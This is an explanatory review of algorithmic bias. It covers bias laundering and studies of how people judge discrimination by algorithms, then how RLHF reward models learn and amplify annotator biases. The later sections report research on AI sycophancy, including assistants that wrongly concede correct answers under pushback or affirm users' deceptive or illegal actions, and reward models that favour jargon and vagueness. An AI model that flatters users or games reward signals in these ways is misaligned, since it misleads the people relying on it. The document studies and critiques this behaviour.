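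Full access may still not be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires women only if they did badly in interviews. A model trained on how these women performed would underrate other women. If nobody recorded the interviews, the stored data would not reveal why. Jung and colleagues point out that the training of language models is complex and still poorly understood, and that nothing guarantees that their hiring recommendations match how productive applicants would be. An investigator of a language model may therefore find no single label to replace.

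The table shows which kinds of bias each test can detect when its assumptions hold. A proxy is a recorded fact, such as a postcode, that partly reveals a person's group.

| Test | Direct use of race or sex | Bias through proxies | Slanted label | Errors about people the judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the criterion covers them |
| Retraining on another label | Only if the label caused it | Only if the label caused it | Yes, if the new label is better | Only if the new label covers them |
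| Matched cases | Yes | Only for the feature changed | No | No |
| Chance assignment to judges | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random overruling | Yes, where model and judge disagree | Yes, where they disagree | No | Yes, where they disagree |

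## Objectivity: how a score comes to be seen as neutral

A biased program can stay in use for years even when a simple test would expose it. The program at St George's had done all the initial screening for four years by the time Collier tested it by entering the same applicant twice. Critics explain such delays as *bias laundering*, in which people trust a score because a program produced it and so don't look for the prejudice the program copied from human judges.

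### Three conditions for bias laundering

An organisation launders bias if three things are true. Its model keeps some of the bias of the people it learned from. The organisation, or the company that sold it the model, presents the model as neutral. And people therefore examine the model's decisions less closely than they would if a person had made them. Each of these can happen without the other two:

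| Case | Biased | Presented as neutral | Less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS finds that e-rater overrates essays from mainland China, reports the gap and keeps e-rater's marks out of the results | Yes | No | No |
| A city gives out school places by a fair lottery, which parents watch closely | No | Yes | No |
| A firm stops checking a fair scoring program to save money | No | No | Yes |
| St George's lets its program screen applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |

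Only the last case is bias laundering. Other cases are harder to classify. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its answers, so that anyone can run it. Tripathy and Buckmann could look for hidden racial differences inside Gemma 3 because Google had published its weights. But publishing the weights only makes scrutiny possible, and a lender could still launder bias with such a model by telling applicants that it must be fair because anyone can check it, when nobody has checked it.

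A developer who discloses a model's bias is not presenting it as objectivity, but a customer might be. Suppose a developer warns in the manual for an essay-scoring engine that it scores Japanese speakers half a point too low. A school buys the engine and tells parents, who never see the manual, that its scores are objective. Whether bias is presented as objectivity depends on what the people affected are told, so the criticism applies to a particular use of a model and not to the model itself.

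A model can also be less biased than the people it replaced and still make the remaining bias look objective. Imagine an admissions panel that takes five points off the scores of applicants with foreign names. Complaints reduce the penalty by a point a year until it disappears. A model that replaced the panel would take off only two points, but because the college calls it neutral, nobody complains and the penalty never changes. These applicants would do better under the model for the first three years and worse from the fifth. By the eighth year, the yearly penalties would add up to 16 points under the model, compared with 15 under the panel.

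*Want Less Biased Decisions?*, an article defending algorithms, objects that critics rarely ask how well an organisation would do without algorithms. That comparison is necessary, but it should include how the human decision-makers' bias would have changed over time. The college could keep the model's advantage and avoid the charge of laundering bias by announcing that the model still takes off two points.

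### Why rules carry authority

The term "bias laundering" echoes a 2016 talk, *The Moral Economy of Tech*, in which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called machine learning "money laundering for bias". The same year, the data scientist Fred Benenson used "mathwashing" to mean presenting subjective choices as mathematics. Critics of predictive policing soon made the same charge. *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) quotes Couchman's complaint that predictive policing puts a "neutral technology veneer" on existing discrimination.

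People trusted impersonal rules long before they had computers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials tend to adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them, not because the rules give better answers than their own judgment. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed formal cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies, railroads and power companies were attacking its choice of projects. Victorian actuaries, whose position was more secure, resisted Parliament's attempts to replace their judgment with fixed rules.

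If Porter is right, an organisation is most likely to adopt a score when people already suspect it of favouritism. The score rightly eases some of that suspicion, since a clerk who must follow a fixed rule cannot favour a friend. But it does not remove prejudice in the rule itself, and it may persuade people that they no longer need to look for any.

### How people react when a program discriminates

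Psychologists have tested this by describing the same unequal outcome to different people and varying only whether a person or a program caused it. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to see bias in a gender or racial disparity when an algorithm had produced it. This held for both the general population and members of stigmatised groups. Participants believed that an algorithm ignores who a person is and applies the same rules to everyone. Algorithms do apply rules consistently, but the results can still be biased. Their belief also made participants more willing to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against possible discrimination.

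Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, looked at what happens once people know about the discrimination. In most of their eight studies, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had found that whoever rated the applications, either a human resources specialist or an algorithm, systematically gave women lower ratings. Participants then answered questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

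| Question | Participants | Average for the specialist | Average for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it objective? | 230 | 25 | 51 |
| Is it prejudiced? | 230 | 72 | 54 |
| Does the discrimination outrage you? | 770 | 73 | 61 |
| Do the company's hiring practices outrage you? | 458 | 60 | 65 (not a significant difference) |
| Is the company liable for intentional discrimination? | 225 men | 67 | 49 |

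The reduction in outrage seems real but moderate. Among the first 240 people who answered that question, the difference was not statistically significant, and Bigman and colleagues then recruited more. Adding participants after a nearly significant result makes a false positive more likely. However, they found the same effect in five further experiments, including one with a roughly representative British sample of 1,503, where it was smaller (0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.42). Even in the algorithm group, average outrage was well above the middle of the scale.

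The result for the company itself is less clear. Before participants heard about any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that let an algorithm screen applicants than at one that used a specialist (24 points compared with 11). News of discrimination then raised outrage less for the algorithm (41 points) than for the specialist (49), so outrage at the two companies ended up about equal.

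The lower rating for legal liability may also be reasonable, because the question was about intentional discrimination and an algorithm has no intentions. The lower rating would matter most where the law recognises only intentional discrimination, as the CFPB now says of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Technical knowledge did not reduce the effect. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference between their outrage at discrimination by a person and by an algorithm. Information about the people behind the program did change the reaction. In a study of 783 people, participants who read that the algorithm came from a company hostile to women were as outraged by it as by a human discriminator. Those who read that the company treated women well were less outraged than those told nothing about it, although the algorithm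 discriminated in the same way.

People affected by a model may not realise that it was trained on human judgments. Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, report seven studies in which people tended to assume that algorithms discriminate less than humans because they are more accurate and less emotional. People who expected discrimination were therefore more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, report that this preference disappeared when people learned that such algorithms are trained on earlier human judgments.

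Choi and Chao ran six experiments with 2,794 participants, mostly about decisions at work. When a decision went against participants, they thought it was fairer and reacted less negatively if it came from AI rather than a person. Reminding them that AI can be biased narrowed this difference. The finding matters because people who lose out are the most likely to complain, and complaints are one of the main ways an organisation learns about a bias.

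### Evidence that scrutiny does not always fall

Other studies have found no such effect, or the opposite one. Hobson and colleagues had 642 British residents read about a police decision that an officer had made either from experience or with an algorithm. Their abstract says that people found the algorithm's decisions less fair, but their analysis found no significant overall difference in perceived fairness (p = 0.24). People did trust the algorithm's decisions less. Participants thought the algorithm slightly fairer for deciding whether to stop and search someone, but the officer fairer for deciding whether to send more police to a crime hotspot. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial bias in stop and search, so people may see less to lose in handing that decision to an algorithm.

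Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found that people judged identical loan assessments less fair when they believed a model, rather than an analyst, had made them. These results don't directly contradict Bonezzi and Ostinelli, whose participants saw a disparity and judged whether it was biased. People may dislike decisions by machines in general and still be slow to suspect a machine of prejudice.

An algorithm can also provoke more public anger than human decision-makers do. In the summer of 2020, after the pandemic disrupted A-level exams, an algorithm determined students' results in England and downgraded almost 40% of them. After a public outcry, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' predictions. Students could see what they had lost by comparing the algorithm's grade with their teacher's, whereas a rejected job applicant usually has nothing to compare the decision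 with.

Members of groups that suffer discrimination may be harder to reassure. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) examined 2,244 complaints by older Americans to the CFPB that mentioned algorithms or computers. Complaints with words such as "unfair" or "bias" were more negative in tone, though this is weak evidence because those words are negative. In one experiment, 191 women rated a company 2.5 out of 7 if its hiring algorithm discriminated against women and 3.6 if it favoured them. In another, 366 African Americans read about a hospital whose facial recognition system had made mistakes. When the system had worked badly for Black people, participants were less willing to recommend the hospital if they learned that the cause was unrepresentative training data (3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.0).

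These experiments show that people object when an algorithm harms their own group, and that the explanation they hear affects how strongly they object. But none of the experiments included a human decision-maker for comparison, so they cannot show whether people would have objected more to a person.

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining how algorithms learn changes people's opinions. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told 716 people about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Explaining that such algorithms learn from past human decisions made little or no difference to their opinions, whereas similar information had removed the preference for algorithms in Jago and Laurin's research. This is possibly because Lima's participants already knew that the algorithm discriminated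 and mostly thought it unfair, so they learned little that mattered from the explanation.

Lima and colleagues also told some participants about the history of discrimination in hiring. White participants became more critical of the algorithm, but participants from racial minorities became more favourable to it, perhaps because the history made human recruiters look worse. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues found a similar contrast effect in a larger survey. They asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters, and varied which question came first. People viewed AI more favourably if they had thought about human recruiters first, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. A company can therefore make its model look fairer by talking about human prejudice,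 without giving any evidence about the model.

Putting judgments in a program can also help people notice their own bias. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes research in which Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people rate Lyft drivers and Airbnb hosts, then showed them the ratings again. Participants were more likely to see bias in their own ratings if they believed the ratings came from an algorithm or another person. A manager who is sure she is fair might therefore recognise a prejudice in a model of her decisions that she would deny in herself.

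The experiments support a limited version of the charge that models launder bias. People tend to presume that a program is not prejudiced, which makes them slower to suspect discrimination and somewhat less angry when they learn of it. But the presumption weakens when they can see how the program has harmed them or who made it. Nearly all of the studies measured opinions about invented cases, so they provide little evidence of how often real organisations stop checking.

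### Human review as a safeguard

Many organisations answer worries about bias by having a person make the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people from the general public, who screened job applicants in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four of the candidates, two white and two from another racial group, were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. All five were men, and their names and memberships of student or cultural organisations indicated their race.

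Participants first chose without help. They then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had fixed in advance. Some were balanced. Others moderately favoured one group, by about as much as three real language models had favoured white candidates in a simulation, and the rest recommended only one group. Because participants had to choose three people, they always picked a majority from one group or the other:

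| Recommendations | Mostly white choices, high-status jobs | Mostly white choices, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people reproduced that bias almost exactly. They resisted the most extreme recommendations a little, but still followed them most of the time. Even participants who said the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions.

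The experiment probably overstates how readily a professional would follow the system's recommendation. The participants were not recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job. The four suitable candidates were also about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment does not show that people would accept a recommendation to hire someone plainly worse.

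But reviewers in real offices, like these participants, see one case at a time. A fair system that recommended two of the four suitable candidates at random would pick both white candidates in one list out of six, so a single such list is no reason for suspicion. Five in a row would happen by chance only once in 7,776 times. Each participant saw at most one list from the most biased system. A recruiter who handles a few vacancies a year, or shares them with colleagues, may never see enough lists to notice the pattern.

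People seem to rely less on a biased system when they notice its bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found this in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an earlier experiment with 260 people and recommendations that favoured German or Turkish applicants. As a different remedy, Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. This made their choices about 13% less stereotyped, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

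Reviewers who overrule a program may not improve on its decisions. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not. Human review can also contribute to bias laundering. If a recruiter approves a biased list without changing it, the company can say that a person made every decision, which may reassure applicants who distrust algorithms.

### Correcting a model once for everyone

Defenders of algorithms reply that bias is easier to remove from a program than from people. Bigman and colleagues accept this point and credit it to Mullainathan. A programmer can make one edit that removes a penalty for foreign names for all future applicants, but an employer who sends recruiters on a training course cannot be sure that any of them has become less biased.

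This is a good reason to prefer a model that someone is checking. Without checks, a biased program might affect many thousands of applicants, while a prejudiced recruiter might affect hundreds. The reply therefore depends on disclosure, and a general notice that "AI may be biased" is unlikely to be enough.

Applicants need to know that a model scored them and whose judgments it learned to predict. Otherwise, someone who believes a person rejected her on merit has no reason to ask for the model to be tested. Outside investigators need to be able to run invented cases through the version in use and to see its decisions broken down by group, because the totals show patterns that a single reviewer misses. To tell whether a difference between groups is a mistake, they also need evidence of merit or risk that did not come from the people whose judgments the model was trained on.

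Someone must then have the power to order a correction and make sure it reaches everyone who uses the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for all its customers at once, but if a developer has published the weights, people who have downloaded them can go on using the old version.

Hiring systems rarely meet these requirements. Wilson and colleagues report that outside audits of the systems' fairness are very rare and that companies' own statements about it are often vague.

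## Reward models: learning from annotators' preferences

A reward model scores an AI system's answers during training, so few of the people it affects ever see those scores. Like an essay-grading engine, it learns from human judgments that no later outcome can confirm. But developers also use its scores to change how the AI system behaves, which can turn a slight preference among annotators into a fixed habit in the system.

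### From comparisons to rewards

Developers begin with a language model that can already answer questions. It writes two answers to the same question, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second language model to give each answer a single number, its *reward*, which tends to be higher for the answers annotators chose. They then train the first model to write answers with high rewards. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

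The usual link between choices and rewards is the *Bradley–Terry formula*, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of two answers to the same question. The chance that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of rA − rB. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers look for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Adding five points to the reward of every answer to a question would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on differences.

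If two answers are equally good but 60% of annotators prefer the longer one, the formula gives that answer a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The next stage rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the AI system for moving far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If λ is 0.1, the multiplier for the long answer is about 58 times the multiplier for the short one (1.5 to the tenth power). A system that used to write long and short answers equally often will now write long ones about 98% of the time.

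| Annotators who prefer the long answer | Reward gap | Long answers after weak training (λ = 1) | Long answers after strong training (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 77% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |

With a λ of 1, the system reproduces the annotators' proportions. Stronger training increases their lean. Glickman and Sharot's face-judging network similarly leaned further when it was forced to choose one answer.

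Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the system write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. If it writes six, at least one will be long 63 times out of 64, so users will again see a long answer about 98% of the time. The size of the reward gap makes no difference here when the answers are otherwise equal, so a preference of 51% among annotators would have the same effect as one of 60%.

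### Where noise and shared bias go

Random choices by annotators shrink the differences between learned rewards. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would pick the better of two answers, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. If half the annotators click at random, the share falls to 70% and the gap to 0.85. Collecting more choices from the same mix of annotators would make the 70% estimate more precise without moving it back toward 90%. But the better answer still has the higher reward, and strong training would produce it nearly every time.

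Real preference data contains considerable noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, as would be expected if people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, reports that even trained annotators often could not confidently say which of two answers was better.

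Biases that annotators share become part of the reward. For example, a short answer might be slightly better than a long one, so that 55% of annotators would choose it if length did not sway them. That gives the short answer a reward advantage of 0.20, but if length adds 0.41 to the long answer's reward, the long answer ends up about 0.20 ahead. Annotators would then choose the worse answer 55% of the time, and a model trained strongly on that reward would produce it about 89% of the time.

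The formula also gives the same reward gap for a mild preference that everyone shares and a strong one that divides people. If 60% of annotators always want long answers and 40% always want short ones, the gap is still 0.41. The trained system will then give long answers to nearly everyone, including the 40% who never want them.

### Annotators' shared habits

Preference data do contain leanings of this kind. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers was laid out as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Neither figure proves a bias, because lists can make an answer clearer and people who know a subject tend to use its vocabulary.

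Annotators' working conditions may also shift their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. In their illustration, a fifth of all comparisons come from annotators in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer as a result. This raises the share of comparisons won by the validating answer from 50% to 53%, which creates a reward gap of 0.12. With a λ of 0.1, a model that had given the two answers equally often would then give the validating one 77% of the time.

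The idea is plausible but untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer predictions and an audit plan but no data from annotators. The evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. Much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Their paper is useful mainly for separating passing moods, which are ordinary noise if they vary independently, from working conditions that give many annotators the same bias. Similar conditions within a workforce also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their choices provide about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

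### What the fitting adds

A reward model can also overvalue a feature that people, on reflection, do not much like. To test this, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote or collected 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature and changing as little else as possible. Three people compared each pair of answers, and the researchers checked whether four reward models scored the majority's preferred answer higher.

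The reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). Disagreement was most common for vagueness and jargon, at more than 50%, and least common for lists, at about 15%, because people liked lists too.

The average of 39.4% is less bad than it sounds, because even a perfect reward model would often conflict with a small group of people. Suppose that in every pair, 60% of people prefer one of the answers. A model that always scored that answer higher would still conflict with the majority of a random group of three about 35% of the time. But this kind of noise cannot push the conflict above 50%, so the results for vagueness and jargon point to a real difference between the reward models and people.

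The likely reason is that a reward model learns which features accompany the chosen answers, whether or not they are the reason for the choice. If jargon accompanies expert content in training, the model learns to reward jargon, even when a rewrite has added it to an ordinary answer. The same problem affects the essay graders that reward sophisticated vocabulary. Retraining supports this explanation. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, the model's disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness.

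### What the pretrained model brings

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already learned much from ordinary text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

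On questions about the best thing, the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher than the Llama-based models did, and words about individual achievement lower. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". The original language models differed in the same way before they were turned into reward models.

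Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. The difference in values between the two was largest at the start and shrank until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. In further runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That amount did not close the gap between either family and models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though their training method was designed to preserve abilities of the original model and may have preserved its values too.

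The two models learned from the same choices, so the annotators cannot be responsible for the difference between them. This is the clearest evidence that a reward model contains more than its annotators' preferences. It is less clear how much the difference matters in use. The main tests covered single-word answers, and Christian and colleagues did not train AI systems on the rewards to see whether they would behave differently. They also did not ask the annotators the same questions, so nobody knows whether "Love" or "Freedom" is closer to what the annotators would have chosen.

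The evidence on dialect is less consistent. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English, each with the same correct answer. Eight of the ten showed a statistically significant difference in average reward, but its direction depended on the task. Across all ten, rewards were higher with standard English for problems about algorithms (by 0.43) and higher with African American English for logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). The difference for mathematics was not significant. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

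The starting model also seems to matter. One reward model built on a basic version of Llama favoured standard English by 0.41 on average, while one built on a version tuned to follow instructions favoured African American English by 0.19. A uniform prejudice among annotators would not produce a preference that reverses between tasks and versions.

Elle's formula puts the two dialects in the question and keeps the answer the same. But Bradley–Terry training compares only answers to the same question, so it doesn't determine whether rewards for one question should be higher overall than rewards for another. Some of the measured gap could therefore also be an arbitrary offset with no effect on the AI system. A test that compared answers in the two dialects to the same question would avoid this problem.

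### Whose opinions earn high rewards

The origin of some biases is unknown. An earlier study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), compared the opinions of Americans with the scores of seven open reward models. It used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with answers from 60 social groups. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, as though the model were a population, and measured how close these came to each group's actual answers.

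The reward models differed a good deal in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups better than others (an average rank correlation of 0.67). They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly.

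The measure itself may produce part of this pattern, so the ranking alone doesn't show that annotators came from the groups that ranked highest. A reward model that favors neither answer to a yes-or-no question gives each 50%. On Elle's scale, its match is 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45, but 0.60 with one that splits 90 to 10. Groups whose members disagree with one another could therefore come out as well represented by reward models that favor neither answer. Comparing each model with one that always gives both answers 50% would show how much of the ranking remains after accounting for this effect.

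Elle also tested for stereotypes, using questions such as whether a Christian or a Muslim man had planted a bomb, with nothing in the text to indicate which. Several reward models gave stereotyped answers high scores, but the pattern varied between models. Elle notes that reward models can score above 95% on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, and still have unknown social biases. Such benchmarks test whether a reward model scores the preferred answer higher, so they have the same weakness as judging an essay grader by its agreement with examiners.

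### Sycophancy in the preference data

The best-studied bias that annotators may share is a preference for *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, an early assistant, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Another assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Assistants also praised the same argument or poem more highly if the user claimed to like it.

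To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which answer the annotator had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

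However, agreement is often the right response, such as when a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to assess both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The paper examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena records votes from visitors to a public website who compare answers from different AI models, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries.

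| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, found that annotators' preference for agreeable answers was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that the data do not support the simple view that annotators generally reward flattery.

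That is a fair reading of the data, but a weak preference can still have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, almost the same as the 60% in the long-answer example. A reward model could also learn to favor agreement in general from the many cases where agreement was right, a risk that Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge.

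The differences between the collections suggest that the annotator's role matters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that annotators reward agreement most when they judge answers to questions they wrote themselves, because any mistake the answer endorses is then their own. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral or personal claims. But the collections also differ in their questions, AI models and instructions to annotators. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have to ask both the person who wrote the question and someone else to judge the same answers.

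### How training enlarges sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes an AI system more sycophantic. For questions in which the user has a false belief, they compare answers that agree with the belief to answers that correct it. When training only weakly optimizes for reward, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if their average is lower. When training optimizes strongly, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement more common even if the average agreeing answer scores badly.

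Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons without training making it more common. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each preference into a reward gap, and a rare but overwhelming preference outweighs several mild ones. Suppose annotators favour the agreeing answer by 60% to 40% in nine pairs out of ten, but choose it only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because it is dangerous. The average reward gap is (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.09, so gentle training will make agreement slightly less common.

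Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement higher in practice. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an unjustified challenge. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with the reward models. The answers that agreed had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they then had an AI system write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

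On most of these questions, the reward model pushed the AI system towards the truth rather than flattery, and a developer who looked only at the average might see an improvement. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that optimising answers against the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. In Shapira's experiment, though, a system was more sycophantic overall after full reward training than before it.

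Sycophancy can also come from the general-purpose language models that developers increasingly use as judges in place of annotators, and these models can favor flattery more often than people do. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the flattering version of an answer about 50% of the time, while three commercial language models preferred it in about 75% to 85% of cases. Reward models chose it about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the individual pairs, not far below the 50% expected by chance.

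The instructions given to an AI judge can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the result doesn't show how a judge's instructions usually affect agreement.

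The largest effect they measured came from placing a profile of the user just before the question, which required no training and raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot's flattery therefore doesn't show that its annotators liked flattery.

### What sycophancy does to users

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study in *Science* in which 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when those actions involved deception or broke the law. The preprint of that study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that participants trusted a sycophantic model more, both to be capable and to be moral, and that those who had discussed a personal conflict with one were less willing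 to repair the relationship.

A chatbot can mislead people in this way without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who is testing a theory and an AI that supplies only examples that fit it. A perfectly rational user who assumes the examples are a fair sample will become more certain without getting closer to the truth. In an experiment with number sequences, people who worked with an ordinary GPT model gained an average of 5.4 points in confidence over three rounds. Random sequences that followed the true rule were more useful because they sometimes contradicted what people expected.

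Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users reward a more accurate assistant. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to three versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

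People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite agreeable. On one test, it sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version.

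Harm to users was harder to find. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails, although people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their views than people who talked to the ordinary one. Each experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate effects. The policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day week, had no correct answers, so the objective version had little chance to show its main advantage. Some people may have disliked its blunt tone more than its disagreement.

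The evidence for serious harm is weaker still. Hopkins and colleagues discuss reports of suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, but say that nobody has established a direct causal link.

Even so, a company that used the ratings to choose among the four versions would reject the one that was most accurate under pressure. If it used the ratings as preference data, the next reward model would learn the same preference from users whose judgment the previous model might already have influenced.

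## Whether preference training can correct its annotators

Preference training could, in principle, give an AI system better judgment than any of the annotators it learned from. This can happen if each question has one best answer, annotators' mistakes differ enough that the best answer is still the most popular, and the model learns how popular each answer is and gives the most popular one.

The second premise is the weak point, because averaging leaves shared bias in place.

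### Models that did better than their teachers

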